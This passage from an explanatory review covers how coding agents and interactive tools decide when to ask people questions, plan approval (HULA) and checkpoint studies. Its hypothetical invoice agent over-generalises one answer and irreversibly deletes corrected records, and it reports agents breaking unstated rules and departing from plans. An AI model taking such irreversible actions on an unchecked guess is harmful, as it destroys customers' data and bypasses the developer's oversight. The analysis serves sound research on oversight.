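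| about 1 million | 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Ideal questions are efficient but vulnerable to mistaken answers, since every answer is final. Enlighten handles mistakes better because an answer changes only a line's suspiciousness rating, which later answers can change again, but it requires developers to answer more questions.

Asking several people also helps. If three people answer each of the four questions independently and the majority decides, each result is right about 97% of the time and all four are right about 89% of the time, but this requires twelve answers. A single developer asked the same question three times will probably repeat any mistake. If each question can separate only one candidate from the rest, finding the right one among sixteen may take up to fifteen questions. TiCoder helps to avoid this by favoring tests that divide its suggestions. The calculation also depends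 on one of the sixteen candidates being right, since otherwise even four correct answers will select a wrong program.

### Scoring designs during a search

Sometimes the tool needs a preference, and there is no correct answer. Search-based software engineering treats a design problem as a search through many possible designs. To divide the invoicing program into modules, such a tool might start with a hundred random divisions, score them with a formula, combine and alter the best ones, and repeat for fifty rounds. A formula can count the links between modules, but it is much harder to write one that measures whether the program's maintainers would find a division sensible. In interactive versions, a person therefore supplies some of the scores, or compares, selects or edits designs.

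This search would produce 5,000 designs, and scoring them all at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours. Long before then, the person scoring them would tire and become careless, much as a long series of permission prompts can wear down a developer's attention. Careless scores could send the search in a poor direction.

Ramírez, Romero and Simons (2019), in *A systematic review of interaction in search-based software engineering*, screened 669 papers and found 26 studies of interactive tools. Their published data sheets, *iSBSE Review Data Extraction*, record when each tool asked for a person's input. Five asked in every round of the search, nine after a fixed number of rounds, and ten between complete searches. In the other two, the algorithm determined the timing. The classification guide for the review (Ramírez, Romero and Simons, 2017) also has a category for tools that people can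 stop at any time to give feedback, but none of the 26 studies falls into it.

The simplest way to limit fatigue is to ask for feedback less often. Another is to show less, and seven of the tools presented one design at a time. Five used the person's feedback to learn a model of her preferences, which can evaluate new designs in her place. This saves the most effort, but the model may repeat her early misjudgements on every later design. In 13 of the studies, feedback stayed in force unchanged for the whole search, and only four let the person withdraw a decision. That seems a poor fit, because people often discover their preferences by looking at alternatives.

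The evidence about real users is limited. Nine of the 26 studies used simulated responses, six of them exclusively, and only two had more than 21 participants. One of those two, *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (Marculescu, Poulding and colleagues, 2015), gave master's students a tool that searches for test cases and lets the tester adjust the importance of different goals. The students produced different test cases with the tool than by hand. In a follow-up, the researchers compared the tool with the same search without interaction and found that the interaction contributed to the results. Different tests can supplement handwritten ones, but these results do not show that they were better.

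### Helping without being asked

In all these designs, the tool determines the questions, and a person may know something useful that none of them cover. Research on fuzzing gives people more scope to contribute such knowledge. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, and LEARN2FIX makes its variants this way. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 44 papers on fuzzing with human involvement and groups them into monitoring and steering.

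A developer can monitor a fuzzer by studying charts and maps of the code it has reached and looking for places where it is stuck. The developer can also steer it, for instance by adding a starting input, ruling out a fruitless path or choosing which inputs it tries first. Suppose a fuzzer feeds random invoice files to an invoicing program, which rejects almost all of them because the total does not match the items. The fuzzer has no representation of the rule that totals must match, so it cannot query the developer about it. A developer who sees thousands of rejections at the same point can recognise the rule and supply a few valid files, and the fuzzer can then alter other parts of them.

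This requires more skill and attention than answering yes or no. Yu and colleagues list the cost of human labour and the difficulty of applying the approach to large programs among its main limitations. Language models can now do some of the expert's work, such as producing structured inputs or extracting a protocol's rules from its documentation. But they also produce invalid inputs and invent details, so according to the survey, people will still need to check their output. Most fuzzers still offer few ways to intervene while they run.

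### When an agent asks the questions

Coding agents can ask questions in ordinary language, about anything, at any point in a run. This makes them far more flexible than LEARN2FIX, but it removes conditions the older tools relied on: that each question could stand by itself, that the person knew the answer, and that the tool could discard any candidate.

Suppose that at action 5 the invoice agent finds two records with the same customer and amount, and asks the developer whether the later one is a duplicate. She looks at the pair and says yes, but the agent treats her answer as a rule for all such pairs. At action 40 it uses the rule to write the command that selects records for deletion, and at action 44 it deletes them. Some of the deleted records were corrected invoices that had the same total as the originals.

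The arithmetic above assumes her mistakes are independent, but here each answer affects the questions that follow. At action 40, the agent might ask whether to delete the duplicates or move them to an archive. She can give a sensible reply without noticing that some of the invoices are not duplicates. Enlighten can recover from a wrong answer partly because all its questions concern the same failing test, which does not change. The agent changes the program between questions, so what it observes later depends partly on her earlier answers. If it has written a test that treats any second invoice for the same amount as an error, the test will pass after the deletion and seem to confirm the rule.

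The developer may also not know the answer. LEARN2FIX's simulated user could consult a corrected program, but nobody has a corrected copy of the invoice table. Even a developer who understands the records needs to know what the agent will do with her reply. "Yes" about one pair is a much smaller claim than "yes" about three thousand, and the question at action 5 does not specify which her answer would cover. Enlighten's participants, who wanted to see where each call came in the execution, had a milder version of this problem. An "Undef" option like TiCoder's would let her say that she doesn't know, as long as the agent then leaves the records alone or asks somebody else.

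Finally, TiCoder can run every suggestion on a test and discard those that fail, which takes some computing time. The invoice agent can do the same with code edits. If the developer corrects her answer before the migration at action 38, she loses some work but no data. After action 44, correcting it cannot restore the records unless someone kept a copy. Even testing candidates can have side effects, since running sixteen versions of the invoicing program against the real mail server could send one customer sixteen invoices.

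Copies of the live system restore part of what the older tools had. The harness could give the agent a copy of the database and a mail server that delivers nothing, or run several agents on separate copies and ask the developer to compare the results. This works as long as the copies match the live system in the ways that matter, but a test copy can easily omit old corrections and other oddities in the data.

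LEARN2FIX's method still suits a single decision within the run. Before action 44, the agent could send someone in accounts twenty pairs of records that test its rule, each with its dates and related emails. It could then revise the rule and list what it would delete. According to the table above, a person who is right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. The rule should therefore still work if a few answers are wrong, and the agent should move the records to an archive before anyone considers deleting them.

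## When a tool should ask and when it should act

LEARN2FIX, Enlighten and TiCoder are built to ask questions, usually up to a fixed limit. A coding agent can also act on its best guess without asking, so its designers need a way to decide when an answer is worth interrupting a person for. Designers of office software faced the same choice in the 1990s, and a rule from that time still helps explain what researchers now find when testing coding agents.

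### Mixed-initiative design

Interface researchers in the 1990s disagreed about whether to build software agents that act for the user or better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) argued for combining the two, so that either the person or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

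Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern whether to act or ask. A system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the advantages and disadvantages of acting, ask when a question would settle an important doubt, and time its interruptions to suit the user's attention. Other principles limit the harm from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start, stop and correct the automation easily, and an uncertain system should do less but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of picking a day. The remaining principles are that automation should be worth having, behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

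The choice itself rests on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of opening the calendar is

*p* × (value of opening it when she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of opening it when she does not)

The system works out the same sum for asking and for doing nothing, and takes the option with the highest total. With some invented values:

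| | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At *p* = 70%, opening the calendar is worth 0.76, asking 0.87 and doing nothing 0.72, so LookOut should ask. With these values, it should do nothing below 40%, open the calendar above about 86%, and ask in between. The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should then be more certain before opening one. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

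### A rule for one decision

An agent with a ticket to complete has less reason to do nothing, so the choice is mostly between asking and acting. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has understood correctly, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of interrupting the developer. Acting on the guess costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose the invoice agent is 90% sure that a customer with two billing contacts should get only one email, and answering a question would take the developer 5 minutes. If a wrong guess would waste 120 minutes, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would waste only 20 minutes, the average is 2 minutes, so it should act. Asking and guessing take the same time on average when a wrong guess would waste 50 minutes.

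This version assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. If asking prevents it with probability *q*, the benefit is *q*(1 − *p*)*L*. With a *q* of 30%, asking about the 120-minute mistake saves 3.6 minutes on average, so it is no longer worth 5 minutes of the developer's time. A vague question can therefore take more time than it saves.

Interruptions also vary in how much they distract the developer and delay the agent, which could wait two hours for an answer if she is in a meeting. The agent can reduce the delay by continuing with work that does not depend on her answer. It can also save several small questions and ask them together, provided that none of them affects what it does in the meantime.

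### Many dependent steps

Horvitz's analysis covers one decision at a time. In a long run, the time lost to a misreading grows with the number of later steps that build on it. If each step takes 4 minutes to redo and *k* steps depend on the misreading, *L* is 4*k* minutes. With *p* at 90% and *c* at 5 minutes, the agent should ask when 0.1 × 4*k* is greater than 5, or when more than 12 steps depend on the answer.

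If all 40 actions after the invoice agent's diagnosis depend on it, acting on a guess that is 90% likely to be right wastes 16 minutes on average, so the agent should check the diagnosis with the developer. A doubt that first arises at action 55 can affect only five more actions. Guessing then wastes 2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead, as long as a mistake would only require rework.

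This favours early questions, but a question at action 1 would probably be poor, because the agent has not yet read the code and might ask about things the code makes clear. The best time to ask is after the agent has read enough to ask something useful and before it does work that depends on the answer. Earlier methods adjust how confident an agent must be to proceed without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticises them for assuming that information is equally useful at any point in the run.

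### Irreversible actions and misplaced confidence

Action 44, the deletion of stored records, shows why an agent needs to consider more than the time it would take to redo its work. Running a corrected deletion command might take 4 minutes, so an agent that is 90% sure would expect to lose only 24 seconds by going ahead without asking. But running the corrected command does not restore the records that were deleted by mistake.

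The calculation could use a larger loss, such as the two weeks, or about 4,800 working minutes, that staff might need to reconstruct the records. The agent should then ask unless it is about 99.9% sure. Nobody can measure an agent's reliability that finely for a decision it has never faced. If the records are gone for good, the loss can't be measured in minutes, and much of it falls on customers and the accounts department, not on the developer. Requiring approval for such an action, however confident the agent is, or making the action reversible is safer. Moving the records to an archive, for example, follows Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from wrong guesses.

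The rule also fails if the estimate of *p* is poor. An agent that reports 98% confidence but is right only 80% of the time would estimate the average loss from a possible 120-minute mistake at 2.4 minutes and act, when the true average is 24 minutes. Such overconfidence is especially likely when an agent has misunderstood a request, because it may have found nothing unclear in it. If the invoice agent never considers that two equal amounts might be an invoice and its correction, it will see no reason to ask.

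### Asking when programs disagree

ClarifyGPT, an early system for deciding when a code generator should ask, compares the behaviour of several programs instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a clear request should lead a model to write programs that behave alike, even if the code differs. Their system has the model write several programs for the same request, then runs them on a large set of generated inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by behaviour, gives the model one from each group, and prompts it to work out what is unclear and write questions about it. For example, the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements" might produce some programs that sort in ascending order and some that sort in descending order, so the system asks the user about the order.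 TiCoder also compares candidate programs, but it asks about the result of a particular test.

Mu and colleagues used MBPP-sanitized, a set of 427 short programming problems with descriptions averaging 14.5 words, and did not make the problems ambiguous themselves. The check flagged 140 of them. Ten researchers and developers answered the questions, which averaged 2.85 per flagged problem, with three people answering for each problem. GPT-4 solved 70.96% of all 427 problems without questions and 80.80% with the answers. On a version with about 100 tests per problem instead of three, the share rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

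The participants could see each problem's test cases, including the expected outputs, and the researchers used the same tests to grade the code in the first comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that revealed what the tests required. The check also cannot distinguish an unclear request from a hard one, where programs disagree because some have bugs. If the model misreads a request in the same way every time, all the programs will agree and the user will get no question.

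### How well coding agents notice missing information

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested agents on larger tasks. The researchers took 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 Python projects. Each issue had tests to check a solution. GPT-4o, a language model, reduced every issue to a short summary without the details needed to solve it. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change, and the researchers instructed it to say "I don't have that information" when a question went beyond these.

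The researchers tested whether agents notice missing information by giving them either a full issue or a summary, along with the option to ask questions. In a neutral prompt, they allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In a stronger one, they told it that its success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Failed to ask about a summary: neutral prompt | Asked about a full issue: neutral prompt | Failed to ask about a summary: strong prompt | Asked about a full issue: strong prompt |
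|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If an agent asked at random, its rates of asking unnecessarily and of failing to ask when it should would add up to about 100%, whatever the prompt. Llama's do, so the stronger prompt made it ask more often without making it better at judging when to ask. Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made few mistakes of both kinds, and it needed the strong prompt. The summaries were also probably easier to recognise as vague than most real vague requests, which more often keep error messages and pieces of code. An agent has less reason to ask when an issue omits a single important detail. The test counted only questions in the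 first three turns, so an agent that discovered the gap later would count as having missed it.

In a separate experiment, the researchers required agents to ask about the summaries. The answers improved every model's success rate, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama reached only 54%. Because these agents had to ask, the figures overstate the benefit for agents that usually don't.

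The quality of the questions also varied. Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions per issue on average and Qwen asked six, yet they obtained about the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked about the program's behaviour, which a user is likely to know. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details the simulated user could not supply. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and then searched for them anyway.

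### Newer benchmarks

The models in *Ambig-SWE* date from 2024 and 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks such as setting directory permissions and producing reports from access logs. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For instance, one incomplete version replaced a request for an exact count of a file's lines with a request for a "suitable" summary, and another named the file without specifying what to produce. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the incomplete versions, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

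The effect depended on what was unclear:

- Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information.
- Unclear context raised the average cost by 66,600 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) without improving success.
- Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the task's rules fell by 73.0 points.

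The last figure shows how easily an agent can finish a task while breaking a rule that the user forgot to mention. It does not measure disobedience, because the evaluation applied every rule even when the agent had no way of knowing it. The rule that corrected invoices must stay in the database is missing from the invoice ticket, and the agent can complete the ticket without knowing it.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. They concluded that answers could let agents finish much of the unfinished work but would leave most of the broken rules unresolved. This fits the problem with estimating *p*, because a missing goal often stops an agent and gives it an obvious reason to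 ask, whereas a missing constraint may leave no sign. How often agents asked and how much answers were estimated to help also varied more between harnesses than between models, so the program around a model may affect asking more than the choice of model does.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested the latest models on general computer use rather than coding, with simulated users who left some of their requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of all models' 609 questions, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned requirements the user had already stated. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement on information-finding tasks, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements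 when they received the original request.

How often a tool asks for clarification is a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, finds that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that one benchmark, HiL-Bench, penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask. It also reports that another, LHAW, which has 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks, found that models differ widely in when and how they seek clarification. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

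### What simulated users can show

Most of these experiments used simulated users instead of people. A simulated user can answer thousands of questions cheaply and follows the same instructions each time, so researchers can compare agents fairly. They can see whether an agent asks for useful information and whether it uses the reply. Because they have a complete version of each task, they can also measure how far the answers restore the agent's success rate.

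A simulated user cannot show the drawbacks of interrupting a person, because it does not lose its train of thought, leave for a meeting or grow tired of questions. These experiments therefore measure part of the benefit of asking but not *c*, so they cannot establish how often an agent should ask. They also start from a written answer, whereas a real customer who reports duplicate invoices may not know the cause, may be wrong about it, or may change her mind when she sees the result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

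ClarifyGPT is one of the few papers to compare people's answers with simulated ones on the same problems. GPT-4 solved 80.80% of 427 problems with people's answers and 78.69% with simulated ones. The results are close, but the simulated user also saw the test cases. This suggests that a model can stand in for a person who has the solution to a short problem in front of her, but it is little evidence that a model can stand in for someone who has to remember why a company stored two invoices for the same amount.

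### Checkpoints that do not depend on doubt

An agent that does not detect its own misreading will not ask about it, but a designer can still make it stop for a check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended Horvitz's approach to choose these checkpoints, the planned points at which an agent waits for a person to respond. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking travel. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When people found an error, they usually searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo everything that followed.

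The researchers turned this pattern into a model of how long a task takes. It combines the time for each check with the time for finding an error and redoing the work, weighted by the chance that an error has occurred. The method works backwards from the last step, calculating the best next checkpoint from each position. It estimates the chance of an error from agents' past performance rather than from an agent's confidence in a particular step. Even a fairly reliable agent needs checks on a long task, because its small chances of error accumulate, as a person's do over a series of questions.

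In a test of the method, 48 people from a university community each supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks took 8 to 16 steps. Every participant did each type of task once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, with an error planted at the same position in both versions. Each participant also did one extra task without an error. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference.

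*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 81% figure in support of a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer. The figure is reasonable evidence that people dislike finding an early mistake only at the end, but the tasks did not involve coding and lasted only a few minutes. The comparison also left out checking every step, so it cannot show how many checkpoints are too many. The time saving appears to come only from the paired tasks, all of which contained an error. By the researchers' accuracy estimates, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs extra checkpoints only add time.

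A small survey in software engineering gives this some support. Shukla and colleagues questioned 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The checkpoint model measures only time, so it has the same weakness as the simple rule when an action is irreversible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. In the invoice run, the agent would then stop before the migration, the deletion and the push. They also point out that early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal, and propose that agents show the user a plan before starting work.

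## Approving the plan before the code is written

When an agent shows a developer its plan before writing code, she can correct a misreading while it is still easy to fix. The agent reads the ticket and the relevant code, then describes the changes it proposes. The developer can edit the plan, send it back or approve it, and the agent starts coding only after she approves. This checkpoint works even if the agent has not detected any ambiguity in the ticket, but the developer then has to spot the mistake herself from a description of the changes, before there is any code to inspect.

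### HULA, from work item to pull request

Atlassian, whose Jira software many companies use to track tasks, built a coding tool around this checkpoint and published detailed results. The tool is called HULA, for "human-in-the-loop LLM-based agents" (an LLM is a large language model). Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, describe it as a team of three: an AI planner, an AI coder and a "human agent", who is the engineer assigned to the task. They work as follows:

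1. The engineer chooses a work item in Jira, such as a bug report, and the code repository it concerns.
2. The planner lists the files it expects to change, and the engineer can correct the list. The planner then writes what to do in each file, for instance "Add tests for the add_subfigure method".
3. The engineer edits the plan, gives further instructions and has the planner write it again, or approves it.
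4. The coder writes the changes. Compilers and linters, which detect errors in code without running it, check the result, and the coder revises it until it passes or the attempts run out.
5. The engineer reviews the code and can again give instructions and ask for a new version.
6. The engineer opens a pull request, which colleagues review in the usual way, or moves the code to a separate branch to finish it by hand.

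For the invoice ticket, HULA's plan might name the file that sends emails and the one that defines the invoice table, with a sentence about each. Approving it would commit the developer to very little, because HULA only drafts code until she opens a pull request. The invoice agent's plan would also include a live migration and a deletion, so approving that plan would be a more serious decision.

### How HULA performed without people

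The researchers first tested HULA with nobody reviewing its plans or code. They ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real issues from open-source Python projects, and on a sample of completed work items from Atlassian.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Atlassian's work items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 500 | 369 |
| Repositories | 12 | 94 |
| Median length of the description | 295 tokens | 75 tokens |
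| Median length of the human-written code | 220 tokens | 1,275 tokens |
| Average share of the right files that HULA found | 86% | 30% |
| Items with exactly the right list of files | 84% | 15% |
| Items whose code passed all the tests | 31% | No tests available |
| Items whose code was very similar to the human-written code | 45% | 30% |

For the last row, the researchers counted similarity ratings of 3 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 4. GPT-4, the language model behind HULA, gave the ratings.

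On Atlassian's own items, the planner missed most of the files it should have found. One likely reason is that engineers there settle many details in meetings and chats, so the written item may be only a line long. The changes were also larger, and the code was in more than ten programming languages. Reviewing the plan should help here, since an engineer who was at the meeting can add a file the planner could not have identified.

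### What happened when engineers used it

Atlassian began a wider release of HULA to 260 practitioners in July 2024 and reached 2,600 by mid-September. The tool was available on more than 22,000 work items, and engineers tried it on 663 of them over two months.

| Stage | Work items | Share of previous stage | Share of all 663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
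| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Team merged the pull request | 56 | 59% | 8% |

Most of the work items that dropped out did so after engineers had approved the plan and seen the code. Engineers did not go ahead with 94 of the plans, and they opened no pull request for 281 of the 376 items that had code. Only 13% of approved plans led to a merge. Either HULA carried out good plans badly, or engineers approved plans whose faults appeared only in the code, and the figures don't show which.

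Some of the lost items may not have been failures. The researchers counted clicks on the button that opens a pull request, so they may have missed engineers who moved the code to their own branch and finished it there. They also had no comparison group using HULA without plan approval, so they could not measure how much the approval step contributed.

In September 2024, the researchers surveyed engineers who had used HULA to generate code at least once, and 109 of the 146 they invited replied. On the plans, 71% agreed that HULA had identified relevant files, but only 41% agreed that the proposed changes matched the work item, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have approached it. On the code, 61% found it easy to understand and modify, but 33% agreed that it solved the task.

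Engineers approved 82% of plans, although only 41% of respondents thought the changes matched the task. The two figures measure different things, since the first counts work items and the second counts people's general impressions, and engineers could improve a plan before approving it. But they may also have approved many plans as good enough to try. That standard is sensible when a bad plan produces only a draft that the engineer can throw away, but it would be a poor one for a plan that includes deleting a customer's invoices.

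In their written comments, engineers most often praised HULA for saving time and effort (24 responses) and for handling simple tasks (18). Their main complaints were code that did not work correctly (25) and incomplete changes (17). Fourteen said it took a lot of effort to describe a work item in enough detail, and 14 had trouble going back to change the output of an earlier stage. When asked for improvements, engineers said they wanted to move between planning and coding, especially when the code was only partly complete.

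### The difficulty of measuring progress

Atlassian's team also found it hard to tell whether new versions of HULA were better. Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents*, a short follow-up with almost the same title. Unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program, are expensive to run on a large scale. Many Jira items have no matching test, so somebody would have to write one. A test also gives only a pass or a fail, so it cannot distinguish nearly correct code from useless code.

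Similarity ratings from a language model are faster and need no special setup. On 203 items, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. But its ratings fluctuated, so the team could not reliably detect improvements of 1–2%. Similarity is also an imperfect target, since a bug often has several correct fixes. Both methods grade the code, and neither measures whether an engineer's edits improved the plan.

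The deployment figures date from mid-2024 and reflect GPT-4's abilities. By early 2025, HULA solved 37.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 31%. Atlassian's undated post *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests but not the number of attempts. Developers were using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by the second half of 2025, and researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. With newer models, more items would probably get from plan to pull request, so the 8% merge rate is a poor guide to current agents. The engineers' willingness to approve plans they had reservations about may have changed less, since it depends more on people than on the model.

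### How experienced developers plan

HULA's designers had the AI write the first draft of every plan, but developers who can choose often write it themselves. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) draws on observations of 13 experienced developers working with coding agents and a survey of 99 others between August and October 2025. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a person trusts the AI's code without carefully reviewing it.

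Two of the 13 developers were only debugging. Of the 11 who were designing something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. Survey respondents also considered agents better suited to following a plan than to making a high-level one. Of those who mentioned following a well-defined plan, 28 thought agents suitable for it and two did not. For high-level planning, such as designing a system's architecture, 13 thought them suitable and 23 did not.

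The developers reviewed the code more closely when they knew the work well. The nine working within their expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar work, specified what they wanted and let the agent lead the coding. They did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. Two of them refused to let the agent install additional software packages. The last developer, also on unfamiliar work, mostly wrote the code himself while the agent explained the existing program.

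One of the three, who was building a login system, had the agent draft a plan and always reviewed it. He or she used general engineering knowledge to make sure each part could be tested. Reviewing a plan can therefore partly make up for limited knowledge of the code. The invoice developer is in a similar position if she knows the invoicing program but has never worked on its database.

Even after approving a plan, developers had the agent carry it out in stages. Two developers had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither ran more than six steps at a time. Another wrote out a series of steps and told the agent to do only the first. Each pause gave the developer a chance to revise the remaining steps.

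The sample was small and probably favoured people who like these tools. Huang and colleagues found 12 of the 13 developers through their own contacts and watched each for only 45 minutes, so they could not follow a project from start to finish. They sent the survey to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6% replied. All but one of the developers they watched and all but two of the survey respondents identified as male. The researchers described how these people worked but did not measure whether planning improved their software. They also note that the tools have since improved, which may have reduced the need to review code line by line.

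### Why people look harder at plans

A plan condenses many actions into a few decisions. The invoice agent takes 60 actions, but its plan might have six steps. At 30 seconds per action, checking all 60 would take the developer half an hour, and many are harmless searches and test runs. She could review the plan in five minutes and examine each step more carefully.

Plans are also easier to read than code. A deletion command contains table names and conditions, whereas the plan might read "remove duplicate invoices, because the resend bug created them". This gives the reason along with the action, and someone in the accounts department could understand it too.

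Finally, a plan is easy to change. Before coding starts, the developer can replace "remove" with "archive" by editing one word. Correcting a wrong diagnosis after 40 actions have built on it takes far longer and cannot bring back deleted records. She therefore has good reason to be demanding at this stage, and people do seem to be. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly reject 39% of its plans, a far higher share than for single actions, though a plan also contains more to object to.

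An agent has to read enough before it can propose a good plan, just as it does before it can ask a good question. In the invoice run, action 20 is a good point to stop because the agent has a diagnosis and hasn't changed anything yet.

### Plans that look right

People can trust a plan because it is clear and orderly, even when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The tasks were everyday errands, not coding: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the original plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct individual steps as the agent carried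 them out, and others could do both or neither.

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give the right result. They called a participant's trust "calibrated" if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. For the three tasks with correct plans, between 75% and 97% of participants had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group. For the three with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% did. The average over all six tasks was about 50%, the same as if everyone had trusted every plan.

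This measure is rather harsh because it counts the credit card plan as flawed, even though the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. Trusting that plan was not unreasonable. The currency plan is better evidence. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so one transaction never took place. In the two groups that could not edit the plan, it failed every time, yet 89% and 80% of participants trusted it.

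Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made plans that were already correct worse on average. Involving people during execution helped more consistently. On the trip task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. Among participants who could not edit the plan, the success rate was 23% if they could correct individual steps and 6% if they could not.

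A professional developer may judge plans better than these participants did, because she knows more about her own program than they knew about the agent, and because current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo. But expertise does not fully protect her, since many of the programmers in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment submitted wrong patches that a tool had suggested.

The invoice plan could mislead her in the same way as the currency plan. The error is in how the agent decides which invoices are duplicates, and the plan may not mention that. "Remove duplicate invoices" sounds like an obvious part of the ticket, so she could read every word of the plan, approve it, and still lose the corrected invoices.

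She would have a better chance if the plan showed more of what the agent intends to do. He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step. For the deletion, that could be the draft command, the number of records it would select and a sample of them. If the sample contained two invoices for the same amount with different tax numbers, she might recognise a correction. This detail makes the plan longer, and some participants in the study already found the plans too detailed, so it makes sense to reserve it for irreversible steps.

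### Agents that depart from the plan

A good plan protects the developer only if the agent follows it. In He and colleagues' study, 235 of the 717 plans with the top rating still led to a wrong result. The agent usually filled in a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount, or failed to produce a valid action.

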